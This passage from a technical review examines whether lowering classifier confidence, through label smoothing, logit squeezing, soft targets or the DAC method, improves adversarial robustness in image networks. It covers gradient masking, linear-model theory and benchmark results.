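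Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019) give the most careful defence of output penalties in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*. They agreed that the penalties fail on their own. On MNIST, networks trained with either penalty had 0% robust accuracy under 40-step PGD. Adding random noise to the training images made robust accuracy much higher. One CIFAR-10 network trained with noise and strong logit squeezing reached 52.30% under PGD-20, compared with 45.84% for an adversarially trained network.

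With 1,000 steps of PGD, however, the squeezed network's accuracy fell to 40.94%, below that of the adversarially trained network. Shafahi and colleagues still considered the trade-off useful because their network took less computation to train and was more accurate on unaltered images. But 40.94% is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, and Mosbach's team had already reduced the accuracy of a smaller network with the same kind of penalty and noise to 1.7%, though at twice the perturbation limit.

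### How a penalty hides adversarial examples

Suppose for a moment that each logit changes linearly with the image. The smallest perturbation that lets class $i$ overtake the true class is then

$$\epsilon_i \approx \frac{z_y - z_i}{\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_i\|_1}$$

The ratio divides the true class's lead by the rate at which an attack can close it. Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced this rate much more than it reduced the lead. For one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the ratio predicted that 54.97% of test images would survive a one-step attack, and 56.22% did.

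Lowering confidence shrinks the numerator, which on its own makes a network less robust. It can help only if the denominator falls faster. In the MNIST experiments, label smoothing alone reduced both by similar amounts, and robustness dropped very slightly. Label smoothing combined with noise reduced the denominator sharply.

The denominator is only the slope at the image itself. The earlier bound on the input margin is a guarantee because it used the steepest slope anywhere. A network can be almost flat right around each image and steep a little further out, and the ratio then greatly overestimates the safe distance.

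PGD is misled in the same way. The gradient formula given earlier can be rearranged as

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\big)$$

Very large logits make this gradient vanish. Smoothing and squeezing prevent this by leaving the wrong classes plenty of probability, but they also make the bracketed differences between the logits' gradients small and erratic. Training pulls the logits of every image towards the same small lead for the correct class, and training noise extends this to points around the image, so the logits hardly change there.

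PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component, so a small gradient doesn't shorten its steps, but it does make their direction unreliable. On a nearly flat loss surface, the signs depend on the closest small bump, so PGD climbs that bump and then keeps stepping back and forth across its top. An image that would flip the label may lie on the far side of a dip, well within the perturbation limit. Mosbach et al. and Engstrom et al. plotted the loss around test images and found surfaces like this for networks trained with logit pairing.

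This condition is gradient masking. The adversarial examples still exist, but the gradient no longer leads to them.

Label smoothing may mislead PGD in a second way. If all nine wrong classes have about the same probability, the sum above averages nine directions, and the attack pushes weakly towards every wrong class instead of strongly towards one. Fu and colleagues found that aiming PGD at the leading wrong class barely strengthened the attack, leaving accuracy at 74.10%. Trying different wrong classes over 18 restarts reduced accuracy to 25.02%, and choosing better starting points reduced it to 0.15%. Getting off the flat region therefore seems to matter more than picking the right class.

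Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, offer a different explanation for the flatness. They argue that smoothed targets always shrink the training gradient for logit $k$, $p_k - q_k$, but this is true only while the network is less confident than its target. When $p_y$ reaches 1, the gradient is zero with one-hot targets but not with smoothed ones.

Their experiment is more convincing than their proof. They trained ResNet-18 networks on one-step adversarial examples, each made after a large random jump, and varied only the amount of label smoothing. Accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 0% to around 75%.

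### Signs of gradient masking

A one-step attack should never reduce accuracy more than a longer attack of the same kind, because the longer attack has more chances to find a high loss. On the label-smoothed CIFAR-10 network, however, accuracy was 67.17% under the one-step attack and 74.83% under PGD-20. The adversarially trained network showed the expected order, with 56.88% under the one-step attack and 51.24% under PGD-20.

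Attacks that don't use the network's gradients shouldn't do much better than those that do. Mosbach and colleagues used SPSA, which instead estimates a slope from the scores of randomly chosen nearby images. Against logit squeezing on MNIST, SPSA left 54.1% accuracy, while PGD, the usual gradient-based attack, left 70.6%. SPSA was also slightly stronger against the adversarially trained network, leaving 92.9% accuracy to PGD's 95.2%, so the size of the difference matters as well as its direction. Adversarial examples made on another network give a similar check. Fu and colleagues found that label smoothing could not withstand examples made on an ordinary network, which an attacker can build without access to the defended network's gradients.

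Another warning sign that a gain may not be real is accuracy that keeps falling as the attacker adds steps or starting points. With logit squeezing on MNIST, accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.0% when the attack used more and larger steps, then to 5.0% with 10,000 starting points.

For newer methods, the most practical sign that a gain is not real is a large improvement under PGD with a small improvement or a loss under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is always somewhat stronger, so a constant difference of three or four points means little, but the difference should not widen when a method is added. The loss floor that Yu and colleagues tried is an extreme case. Zhang and colleagues' certainty-lowering method, DAC, shows the same pattern in one result, where it raised the final accuracy of a large SVHN network by 13.6 points under PGD-20 and by 0.6 under AutoAttack.

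Passing these checks doesn't prove that a gain is real. SPSA exposed some of the weakness of logit squeezing on MNIST, but it still measured 54.1% accuracy for a network whose true robustness was at most 5.0%. Naseer and colleagues found that two published defences mostly passed the usual checks but still lost a lot of accuracy to an attack that took its directions from a second, unmasked network.

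### Softer targets inside adversarial training

When Naseer and colleagues trained with a ten-step attack instead of a one-step attack, most of the masking from label smoothing went away. This is plausibly because the ten-step attack finds points further from each image where the loss is still high, so the network can no longer get a low training loss just by being flat right next to the image. Softer targets are therefore a fairer test of the certainty hypothesis when the network trains on strong adversarial examples.

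Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, were among the first to try penalising confident outputs as a remedy for robust overfitting. They used soft targets from other trained networks, so that each image's target reflected what the image looked like, and averaged the network's weights over training. The combination improved robustness on five datasets. To rule out gradient masking, they tested the networks on adversarial examples made on other models. That check is useful, but a network can pass it and still be weak against a good direct attack. Because they smoothed the weights as well as the outputs, the overall improvement isn't purely an effect of lower confidence.

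Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, made soft targets without any other trained network. Their teacher is a running average of the network's own past weights $\theta_t$. For each unaltered image, it produces softened probabilities

$$P_t(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(f_{\theta_t}(x)/\tau\big)$$

where $\tau$, the temperature, divides the logits and so makes the probabilities more even. The final target mixes these with the one-hot label $\mathbf{y}$:

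$$P(x) = \lambda_x P_t(x) + (1-\lambda_x)\,\mathbf{y}, \qquad \lambda_x = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(\lambda - (P_t^{\text{top}} - P_t^{\,y})\big)$$

The correction in brackets measures the teacher's mistake on that image as its highest probability minus the probability it gives the true class. On CIFAR-10, $\lambda$ rises from 0.7 to 0.95 during training, and $\tau$ falls from 2.5 to 2.

Suppose that late in training the teacher gives a photograph of a cat 60% for "cat" and 30% for "dog". The target is then 62% "cat" and 28.5% "dog". If the teacher instead wrongly gives 50% for "dog" and 30% for "cat", $\lambda_x$ drops to 0.75, and the target becomes 47.5% "cat" and 37.5% "dog". The true class still has the highest probability, but the network no longer has to be nearly certain about an ambiguous picture.

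Wu and colleagues measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack on a ResNet-18:

| Dataset and method | Best, one-hot | Best, soft | Last, one-hot | Last, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AT | 48.81% | 50.38% | 43.19% | 47.18% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 50.10% | 51.02% | 48.17% | 50.40% |
| CIFAR-100, AT | 24.95% | 26.87% | 19.66% | 24.23% |
| TinyImageNet, AT | 18.06% | 19.46% | 15.86% | 18.83% |

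The improvement holds under AutoAttack and at both the best and last checkpoints, so it is larger than early stopping alone would give. This is much better evidence than any from the penalties used without adversarial training. The temporal ensembling of Dong, Xu and colleagues also improved AutoAttack accuracy at both checkpoints.

Part of the gain from soft targets overlaps with the gains from other remedies. Weight averaging alone brought the AT network's best CIFAR-10 accuracy to 49.93%, and soft targets added another 0.92 points. Soft targets added less when combined with both weight averaging and adversarial weight perturbation: 0.46 points on the ResNet-18 and 0.25 on a larger WideResNet-34-10.

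*Soften to Defend Towards Adversarial Robustness via Self Guided Label Refinement* (Li, 2024) takes a similar approach. It softens hard labels and draws on the network's own earlier predictions, on the theory that robust overfitting comes from memorising noisy labels.

### Lower confidence, or better information?

A soft target lowers the probability of the true class and indicates which wrong classes the image resembles. Uniform label smoothing only lowers the probability of the true class. If lower confidence were all that mattered, the two kinds of target should work about equally well at the same level of confidence.

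Wu and colleagues also tested uniform smoothing, because their method reduces to it at infinite temperature. The most robust networks came from moderate temperatures, which preserve the differences between wrong classes. The researchers warn that heavy uniform smoothing can lead to gradient masking.

In a sharper test, Seguin and colleagues trained student networks on unaltered images to copy the logits of an adversarially trained teacher, and the students gained some of its robustness. They then kept the teacher's highest few logits for each image and either shuffled the rest among the remaining classes or replaced them with their average. Slight changes like these could weaken the students' robustness or remove it completely.

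Shuffling leaves each target's logit variance, top probability and entropy unchanged, along with every other measure of its certainty, and removes only the information about wrong classes. Seguin and colleagues concluded that simple penalties on the logits are unlikely to produce robust networks. Their students never trained on adversarial examples, so the experiment doesn't show that certainty is irrelevant in adversarial training. But a gain from soft targets can't be attributed to lower certainty without a control such as shuffled targets.

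### Related methods with other aims

Two methods that explicitly address overconfidence are easily mistaken for tests of the same hypothesis. Stutz and colleagues (2020) proposed confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which trains a network to have low confidence on attacked images so that it can decline to label them. As Zhang and colleagues note, the method aims for robustness against kinds of attack absent from training. Declining to label an attacked image counts as a success for this method, but it would not raise test robust accuracy as the other studies here measure it.

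Setlur and colleagues (2022) proposed RCAD ("reducing confidence along adversarial directions"), which raises the entropy of the network's predictions on images with unusually large perturbations, beyond the range of normal data. It is meant to improve accuracy on new images, not resistance to attack. RCAD is therefore evidence that overconfidence can harm ordinary generalisation, but it does not show whether the same is true of robust generalisation.

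### Robustness with a guarantee

Certified robustness avoids the problem of weak attacks. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to some size can change the predicted label, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on robustness, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

One way to get certificates is to build a 1-Lipschitz network, whose outputs never change by more than its input does, measured in straight-line distance. The difference between two of its logits can change by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the size of the perturbation, so a lead of $\sqrt{2}$ guarantees the label against every perturbation of size 1. This also removes the scale problem, because the network can't enlarge its logits without breaking the limit.

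*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes an attempt to overfit such networks on purpose, using a loss that encouraged a lead of about $\sqrt{2}$ and 3,000 epochs of training on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation. One of the two networks reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images for perturbations of size 1. Certified accuracy on test images was much lower at every perturbation size.

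Weak attacks therefore don't fully explain the gap between training and test robustness. A wide lead on a training image can guarantee robustness for that image and still be a poor guide to robustness on new ones. The experiment tested whether the networks were large enough to fit the data robustly, which they were, but it didn't compare wide leads with narrow ones. Training the same networks with several target leads and comparing their certified test accuracy would test a version of the certainty hypothesis that doesn't involve attacks.

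### Raising confidence instead

Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, went in the opposite direction. They noticed that in many different networks, a sizeable share of images had almost no difference between the two highest logits, and that most successful attacks swapped those two classes. They reasoned that widening the difference would leave fewer images within easy reach. Their loss therefore penalises entropy, which pushes the network to be more confident:

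$$\text{loss} = L - \lambda \sum_{k} p_k \log p_k$$

The penalty improved robust accuracy on MNIST with $\lambda$ set to 4.5, both with and without adversarial training. With $\lambda$ set to 3, it did the same for a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, and the network's accuracy on unaltered images stayed at 94%.

The attacks were weak by later standards. Most tests used a single step towards the class the network considered least likely, which is the hardest to reach. Cubuk and colleagues tested the penalty with PGD only on MNIST. A network that has learned to be extremely confident gives PGD almost no gradient to follow, so those results could easily be due to gradient masking. The one-step results need another explanation, because the loss for the least likely class keeps a strong gradient even when the network is certain. But a network that withstands one step towards the least likely class may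 still fail against an attacker who takes many steps towards the nearest class.

The paper also contains a warning sign, because the penalty brought no significant improvement against black-box attacks, where the attacker can't see the network. Cubuk and colleagues then searched for better architectures instead. No one seems to have repeated the experiment with AutoAttack, so the original result is weak support for raising confidence.

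Fakorede and colleagues provide stronger support. They increased the spread of the probabilities during adversarial training, and their ResNet-18 gained more under AutoAttack than under PGD-20, the opposite of what gradient masking produces.

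## The theoretical argument in a simple linear model

Zhang and colleagues support their hypothesis with a theorem as well as experiments. The theorem concerns a two-class linear classifier, which is simple enough to have an exact formula for robust accuracy. The proof is correct, but certainty as defined in the theorem depends only on robust accuracy, and only a stronger attack lowers this certainty. The theorem therefore only weakly supports the idea that making a network less certain makes it more robust.

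### One strong feature and many weak ones

The data come from a model adapted from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). Each example has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. There are also $d$ weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small. With $\eta = 0.1$, the sign of one weak feature matches the label 54% of the time, but the sign of the sum of 100 weak features matches it 84% of the time.

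The classifier adds up the features and takes the sign:

$$f_w(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\Big(x_1 + \frac{x_2 + \dots + x_{d+1}}{w}\Big)$$

The model has one parameter to learn, $w$, which is the weight on the strong feature relative to each weak one. The adversary can't change the strong feature, but it shifts every weak feature by $\varepsilon$ against the true label, so each weak feature's mean becomes $(\eta-\varepsilon)y$. When $\varepsilon = \eta$, the weak features carry no information about the label, and when $\varepsilon$ is larger, they point to the wrong class.

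Since the sum of the weak features also follows a bell curve, robust accuracy is

$$R_\varepsilon(w) = p\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{d(\eta-\varepsilon)+w}{\sqrt d}\right) + (1-p)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{d(\eta-\varepsilon)-w}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

where $\Phi(u)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $u$. The first term covers examples whose strong feature is right, and the second covers those whose strong feature is wrong.

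Training consists of a single gradient step of size $\alpha$ that raises robust accuracy against the training shift:

$$\hat w = w + \alpha\,\frac{\partial R_\varepsilon(w)}{\partial w}$$

Theorem 1 of Zhang and colleagues applies to training shifts between $\eta - w/d$ and $\eta$, and to test shifts between $\eta$ and $2\eta$. Within these ranges, a larger training shift lowers certainty on the training examples before the step and raises robust accuracy on test data after it.

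### The proof

Zhang and colleagues define certainty in this model as

$$\mathrm{AC} = \frac{2R_\varepsilon^2 - 2R_\varepsilon + 1}{8} = \frac{1 + (2R_\varepsilon-1)^2}{16}$$

Adversarial certainty is lowest when the classifier gets 50% of its attacked examples right, and rises as accuracy moves away from 50% in either direction. A larger shift always lowers the robust accuracy $R_\varepsilon$. Since $R_\varepsilon$ is still above 50% at $\varepsilon = \eta$, it is above 50% for every smaller shift. Certainty therefore falls as the training shift grows towards $\eta$.

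Next comes the effect on the weight. With $\varphi$ for the height of the standard bell curve, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial R_\varepsilon}{\partial w} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\left[p\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{d(\eta-\varepsilon)+w}{\sqrt d}\right) - (1-p)\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{d(\eta-\varepsilon)-w}{\sqrt d}\right)\right]$$

As the training shift grows within the allowed range, the first argument moves towards zero, where the curve is highest, and the second moves away from zero. Both changes increase the gradient, so a stronger training attack produces a larger $\hat w$. The second argument equals zero at the lower end of the range, $\eta - w/d$.

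Finally, a larger $\hat w$ gives higher test robust accuracy. The test shift is larger than $\eta$, so the weak features now mislead the classifier, and giving the strong feature more weight helps.

### A worked example

Take $p = 0.9$, $d = 100$, $\eta = 0.1$ and a starting weight of 5, with a step size of 100 and a test shift of 0.15. Before the step, test robust accuracy is 46.6%. Theorem 1 covers training shifts from 0.05 to 0.10, and the table adds three shifts outside that range:

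| Training shift | Training robust accuracy before the step | Certainty before the step | Weight after the step | Test robust accuracy after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.9% | 0.104 | 5.81 | 49.3% |
| 0.05 | 80.7% | 0.086 | 6.78 | 52.5% |
| 0.10 | 65.3% | 0.068 | 7.82 | 56.0% |
| 0.15 | 46.6% | 0.063 | 8.35 | 57.7% |
| 0.20 | 28.4% | 0.074 | 8.04 | 56.7% |

Lower certainty goes with higher test robust accuracy over only part of the range of attacks. Increasing the shift from 0.05 to 0.10 lowers certainty and raises test robust accuracy by 3.5 points, in line with the theorem. But increasing it again to 0.20 raises both. At 0.20 the classifier gets most of its training examples wrong, and under the formula, consistently wrong predictions count as certain.

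### Certainty without logits

The formula for certainty comes from a table of true and predicted labels, much like the heatmaps. The table's four cells hold the probabilities $R/2$, $(1-R)/2$, $R/2$ and $(1-R)/2$, and Zhang and colleagues average the squares of these values. A true variance would first subtract the mean of the cells, which lowers the result by 1/16 and doesn't affect the theorem. More importantly, the formula doesn't include the logits, although Definition 1 is based on them.

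This is awkward because, if two classifiers face the same attack and both get more than half of the examples right, the more robust one is always more certain. For example, under an attack with a shift of 0.10, the classifier trained with a shift of 0.05 has a robust accuracy of 70.1% and a certainty of 0.073. The classifier trained with a shift of 0.10, which did better in the test above, has a robust accuracy of 72.6% and a certainty of 0.075.

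The theorem avoids this problem by changing the attack and keeping the classifier fixed. Zhang and colleagues explain that the shift directly determines the adversarial examples, so the proof doesn't need a new model to vary their certainty. But their training method, DAC, instead changes the classifier's weights to lower certainty before each ordinary training step.

A similar change to the weight in the linear model makes the result worse. Lowering $w$ from 5 to 4 reduces certainty from 0.068 to 0.066 under a shift of 0.10. The training step then raises $w$ to 6.95 instead of 7.82, and test robust accuracy is 53.1% instead of 56.0%. The theorem therefore can't explain why DAC would work, though this result doesn't show that DAC fails on neural networks.

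If the formula used logits, one half of the argument would hold, namely that a stronger attack lowers certainty. Suppose the two classes have logits of $s/2$ and $-s/2$, where $s$ is the sum inside the sign function. Their variance is then $s^2/4$. For the starting classifier, the average variance falls from 1.90 at a training shift of 0.05 to 1.25 at 0.10.

The comparison between the two trained classifiers, however, then depends on the scale of the logits. These are their average logit variances under a shift of 0.10:

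| Scale of the classifier | Trained at 0.05 | Trained at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feature has weight 1 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Each weak feature has weight 1 | 36.5 | 40.3 |
| All weights scaled to a total length of 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The more robust classifier is less certain in the first row, more certain in the second and equally certain in the third. But changing the scale doesn't change any predicted label.

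### A model that cannot overfit

The gradient step uses the exact robust accuracy over the whole data distribution. There is no finite training set to memorise, so robust overfitting can't occur in this model.

If the linear model is trained for longer with small steps and the training shift stays at 0.05, its weight rises until it settles at about 22. Along the way, certainty on the training examples rises from 0.086 to 0.103, and test robust accuracy under the 0.15 shift rises from 46.6% to 86.0%. The model is meant to explain the networks that motivated the hypothesis, but in those networks test robustness fell as certainty rose late in training.

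Linear classifiers trained on plenty of real data can also avoid a large gap between training and test robust accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, a linear classifier trained adversarially on a two-class version of MNIST had 76.05% robust accuracy on training images and 74.65% on test images. With ordinary training, its robust accuracy on test images was 14.95%. Adversarial training also cut the sum of the absolute weights from 41.08 to 13.69, which limits how far many small input changes can move the score. This fits the theorem's mechanism, in which adversarial training reduces reliance on features that the attacker can easily move.

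### The effect of a stronger training attack

Theorem 1 can be restated without the word "certainty" as a result about attack strength. The training shift is at most $\eta$ and the test shift is always larger, so the classifier trains against a weaker attack than it faces in testing. Strengthening the training attack helps in that situation. Most experiments on robust overfitting instead use the same perturbation limit in training and testing.

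An appendix experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to the situation in the theorem. They trained DAC models at three perturbation limits and tested them all at 8/255. The result for a training limit of 8/255 matches their PGD-20 result for a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Training limit | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 45.51% | 41.49% |
| 8/255 | 52.20% | 45.55% |
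| 12/255 | 53.32% | 47.96% |

Test robust accuracy rose with the training limit, but most of the gain at the best checkpoint came from raising that limit to match the test attack's. At 8/255, the best checkpoint of plain AT reached 49.23%, 3.7 points above DAC at 4/255, so matching the test attack mattered more for these networks than lowering certainty. The experiment has no plain AT models at 4/255 or 12/255, so it doesn't show how much DAC contributed at those limits.

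Robust overfitting tends to get worse at larger training limits, as Wei and colleagues also saw, but the linear model leaves this out too.

In *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) proved that test robust error rises steadily with the strength of the training attack in another linear model. Their model has one informative feature and many features of pure noise, with fewer training examples than noise features. The attacker moves the informative feature towards the wrong class.

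This happens because the attack pushes the two classes closer together along the informative feature. With so few examples, the noise features can separate the classes by chance, so the classifier relies on them more as the training attack grows. The informative feature's share of the weight therefore shrinks, whereas in Theorem 1 the strong feature gains weight.

Clarysse and colleagues found the same effect on real images with attacks that hide part of the object or change its lighting. In one experiment on bird photographs, adversarial training hurt with fewer than 200 training images and helped with more. Most CIFAR-10 work uses faint changes to every pixel instead, so we can't infer from these experiments what happens there. But they show that the conclusion of Theorem 1 depends on which features the attacker can change and on having enough data.

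### The extension to ordinary perturbation limits

In Theorem 1 the adversary leaves the strong feature alone, but an attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the kind used on CIFAR-10, can change every feature. Zhang and colleagues prove that the worst such attack shifts all the features by $\varepsilon$ against the label, including $x_1$. Robust accuracy becomes

$$R_\varepsilon(w) = p\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{d(\eta-\varepsilon)+w(1-\varepsilon)}{\sqrt d}\right) + (1-p)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{d(\eta-\varepsilon)-w(1+\varepsilon)}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

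Theorem 3 reaches the same conclusion as Theorem 1 under extra conditions. The test shift must lie between $\eta$ and $2p-1$, and the starting weight must satisfy

$$w > \frac{\sqrt{(d+d\eta)^2+16d}-(d-d\eta)}{2}$$

The training shift can be at most $d\eta/(w+d)$, and a further condition, which keeps $\hat w$ increasing with the shift, may lower that ceiling.

With the numbers from the worked example, the theorem requires a starting weight above 13.5, so it doesn't cover a weight of 5. The conclusion still holds at that weight in at least one case. Against an $\ell_\infty$ test shift of 0.15, robust accuracy is 43.7% before the step, 48.5% after training at 0.05 and 50.7% after training at 0.095. The conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary. The extension makes the attack more realistic, but it keeps the same definition of certainty and still has no finite training set.

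### Fitting the training data too closely

A theory of robust overfitting has to include a finite training set. Several papers do this by studying interpolation, or fitting the training data perfectly or almost perfectly. They don't mention adversarial certainty, but if certainty is harmful because it comes from fitting the training data too closely, their results should support the link between high certainty and poor robustness.

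Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, studied linear models with more features than training examples. They compared models that fit the data perfectly to models trained with a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights. The penalised models were more robust, even when every label was correct.

Their regression result shows why. Let $a$ be the error in the learned weights along the true direction and $b$ the error at right angles to it. The attacker may only move inputs in ways that leave the true answer unchanged, and the expected squared error under attack is

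$$a^2 + (1+\varepsilon^2)\,b^2 + \sqrt{\frac{8\varepsilon^2}{\pi}\,b^2\,(a^2+b^2)}$$

Without an attack, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the two errors count equally. An attack makes $b$ count for more, because the attacker can exploit only weights that point in irrelevant directions. The ridge penalty increases $a$ but reduces $b$ faster, so it can improve robustness without improving ordinary accuracy.

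For classification, they used adversarial training with an $\ell_\infty$ attack. In simulations with 1,000 examples and 8,000 features, the classifier reached 100% training robust accuracy while the ridge penalty was still fairly strong. Weakening the penalty well beyond that point substantially reduced test robustness. Stopping gradient descent early helped similarly, though they didn't prove this. Flipping some training labels could also improve an unpenalised classifier, because it could no longer fit every example with a wide margin, but the best ridge penalty always did better.

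These results support the idea that training should stop widening margins once the classifier resists attacks on all its training examples. They support adversarial certainty only partly, because a stronger ridge penalty lowered the smallest robust margin but raised the average one when the weights were scaled to the same length. Training without the penalty had widened margins on the hardest examples by narrowing them on easier ones.

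Adversarial certainty is an average over all examples, so on this common scale the more robust classifier may well be the more certain one. Without the rescaling, the robust classifier would tend to look less certain, because the ridge penalty shrinks the weights and therefore tends to shrink the logits. The harm that Donhauser and colleagues describe fits better with accounts in which hard examples cause the harm than with one in which high certainty in general does.

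When the labels are noisy, close fitting causes trouble for a simpler reason. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, considered every method that predicts each training value to within some distance $\delta$. Suppose the noise in training value $i$ is $\xi_i$. An attacker who can move an input $x$ by up to $r$ can move it onto any training point in reach, where the prediction has to copy most of the noise. Even the best such method pays an extra cost of roughly

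$$\mathbb{E}\max_{i:\ \|X_i-x\|\le r}\big(|\xi_i|-\delta\big)_+^2$$

averaged over inputs, where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. Without an attack this cost vanishes, because a new input almost never lands exactly on a training point.

If $\delta$ is large enough, growing as $\sqrt{\log n}$ with the number of examples $n$, the extra error doesn't affect the best possible rate of learning. If $\delta$ stays below a fixed multiple of the noise level, even a small attack can substantially increase the error. Once the attacker can move an input about as far as the typical distance between training points, the worst-case error stops shrinking as data is added, and can even grow because more noisy points are within reach.

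In one of their simulations, with 80 training points, Peng and Yang compared an ordinary smooth curve, a version of it forced to pass within 0.3 of every training value, and another method that fitted every value exactly. Without an attack, the median errors were 0.072, 0.072 and 0.093, respectively. An attack that could move the input by 0.05, on a range from −2 to 2, raised them to 0.158, 0.489 and 0.827.

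This is good theoretical support for the view that fitting noisy labels reduces robustness. It is weaker support for a link with certainty, because regression predicts a number rather than class scores that could be used to measure confidence, and because the analysis measures fit to unattacked training data, not adversarial examples. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, reached a similar conclusion for linear regression. They proved that, in settings where fitting noise does little harm to ordinary predictions, the perfect fit with the smallest weights is still vulnerable to attack.

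But close fitting isn't always harmful. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) proved in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* that an adversarially trained linear classifier can fit every training label, including wrong ones, and still be almost as robust as possible on new data. In their simulations, 10% of the labels were wrong and training error fell to zero. When the classes were far enough apart, robust error on test data approached 10%, the lowest possible with that much label noise. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) extends this kind of result to a two-layer transformer, if the signal is strong enough relative to the noise and the attack isn't too strong.

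The proof of the linear result requires the number of features to exceed roughly the square of the number of training examples. With that many features, the examples are almost at right angles to one another, so the classifier can memorise a wrong label with little effect on its predictions elsewhere. For CIFAR-10, the requirement would mean more than 2.5 billion features, while each image has only 3,072 pixel values.

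## Training a network to be less certain

The second claim in the adversarial-certainty hypothesis is that lowering a network's certainty makes it more robust. Zhang and colleagues tested this with "decreasing adversarial certainty" (DAC), a training method that adds an extra weight update before each ordinary one. DAC improved test robust accuracy under AutoAttack in all 40 of their comparisons with otherwise identical training, by 0.4 to 4.0 points. This is good evidence that DAC helps, but much weaker evidence that it helps by lowering certainty, because no experiment compared DAC's extra update with a different update of the same size.

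### Two updates per batch

For each batch of training images, PGD first attacks the images using the network's current weights, $\theta_t$. DAC then measures the variance of the logits on these adversarial examples and moves the weights in the direction that lowers it fastest. Next, PGD attacks the original images again, this time using the changed weights, $\theta_{t+0.5}$. Finally, the network trains on the new adversarial examples in the usual way. The two weight updates are

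$$\theta_{t+0.5} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathrm{AC}(\theta_t)$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_{t+0.5} - \gamma\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{rob}}(\theta_{t+0.5})$$

Here $\mathrm{AC}$ is the adversarial certainty on the training images, $L_{\text{rob}}$ is the average loss on their adversarial examples, and $\eta$ and $\gamma$ are the sizes of the two steps.

The first update is meant to keep the training examples as ambiguous as the test examples. The second usually makes the network more certain again, so the two updates partly counteract each other throughout training.

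Smaller logits also change what the network learns next. Suppose the true class's logit is 5 higher than those of nine equal rivals. Its probability is 94%, so the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that logit has a magnitude of only 0.06, the gap between the probability and 1. Halving the lead lowers the probability to about 57% and raises the gradient's magnitude to about 0.43, roughly seven times as much. A single DAC update shrinks the logits far less than this, but it also increases the gradient, so images that the network has already fitted continue to influence training.

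Zhang and colleagues called the first update an "extragradient" step, after a technique for problems in which one side minimises what the other side maximises. Ordinary gradient steps can circle the solution to such a problem without ever reaching it. The extragradient method takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and then applies that gradient from the original point:

$$\theta_{t+0.5} = \theta_t - \gamma\,\nabla L(\theta_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \gamma\,\nabla L(\theta_{t+0.5})$$

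DAC differs from extragradient methods in two ways. Its trial step lowers certainty instead of the loss, a difference the researchers acknowledge, and its second step starts from the changed weights instead of the original ones. The mathematical guarantees for those methods therefore don't apply to DAC.

To test whether DAC lowers certainty, the researchers trained networks with AT, TRADES and MART. Every 20 epochs, they took the current network and trained it for one more epoch, once with DAC and once without. With all three methods, the DAC version was less certain on its adversarial training examples. DAC also narrowed the difference in certainty between the best and last checkpoints of AT.

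### A cheaper version

The second attack makes DAC expensive. An epoch took 143 seconds, compared with 80 seconds when each batch needed only one attack. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried DAC_Reg, which adds certainty to the loss as a penalty and makes a single update:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \gamma\,\nabla_\theta\big[L_{\text{rob}}(\theta_t) + \lambda\,\mathrm{AC}(\theta_t)\big]$$

The two methods are closer than they look. If the first step of DAC is small, the gradient of the loss at the changed weights is roughly the gradient at the old weights plus a correction, and the two updates combine into

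$$\theta_{t+1} \approx \theta_t - \gamma\nabla L_{\text{rob}} - \eta\nabla \mathrm{AC} + \eta\gamma\,\mathbf{H}\,\nabla \mathrm{AC}$$

where $\mathbf{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Without the last term, this is DAC_Reg with a penalty weight of $\lambda = \eta/\gamma$. With small steps and matching settings, the two methods should therefore give similar results. Where their results differ widely, either the steps were too large for this approximation or the settings didn't match.

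### Results under AutoAttack

The main experiments used the usual limit of 8/255 and the same 200-epoch schedule as Rice and colleagues. These are the AutoAttack results for the smaller PreActResNet-18 (PRN) and the larger WideResNet-34-10 (WRN):

| Dataset and network | Method | Last, without DAC | Last, with DAC | Best, without DAC | Best, with DAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PRN | AT | 39.66% | 42.78% | 45.71% | 48.20% |
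| CIFAR-10, PRN | TRADES | 44.99% | 46.40% | 48.06% | 48.96% |
| CIFAR-10, PRN | MART | 44.68% | 47.24% | 46.01% | 47.69% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN | AT | 45.84% | 49.75% | 51.94% | 53.33% |
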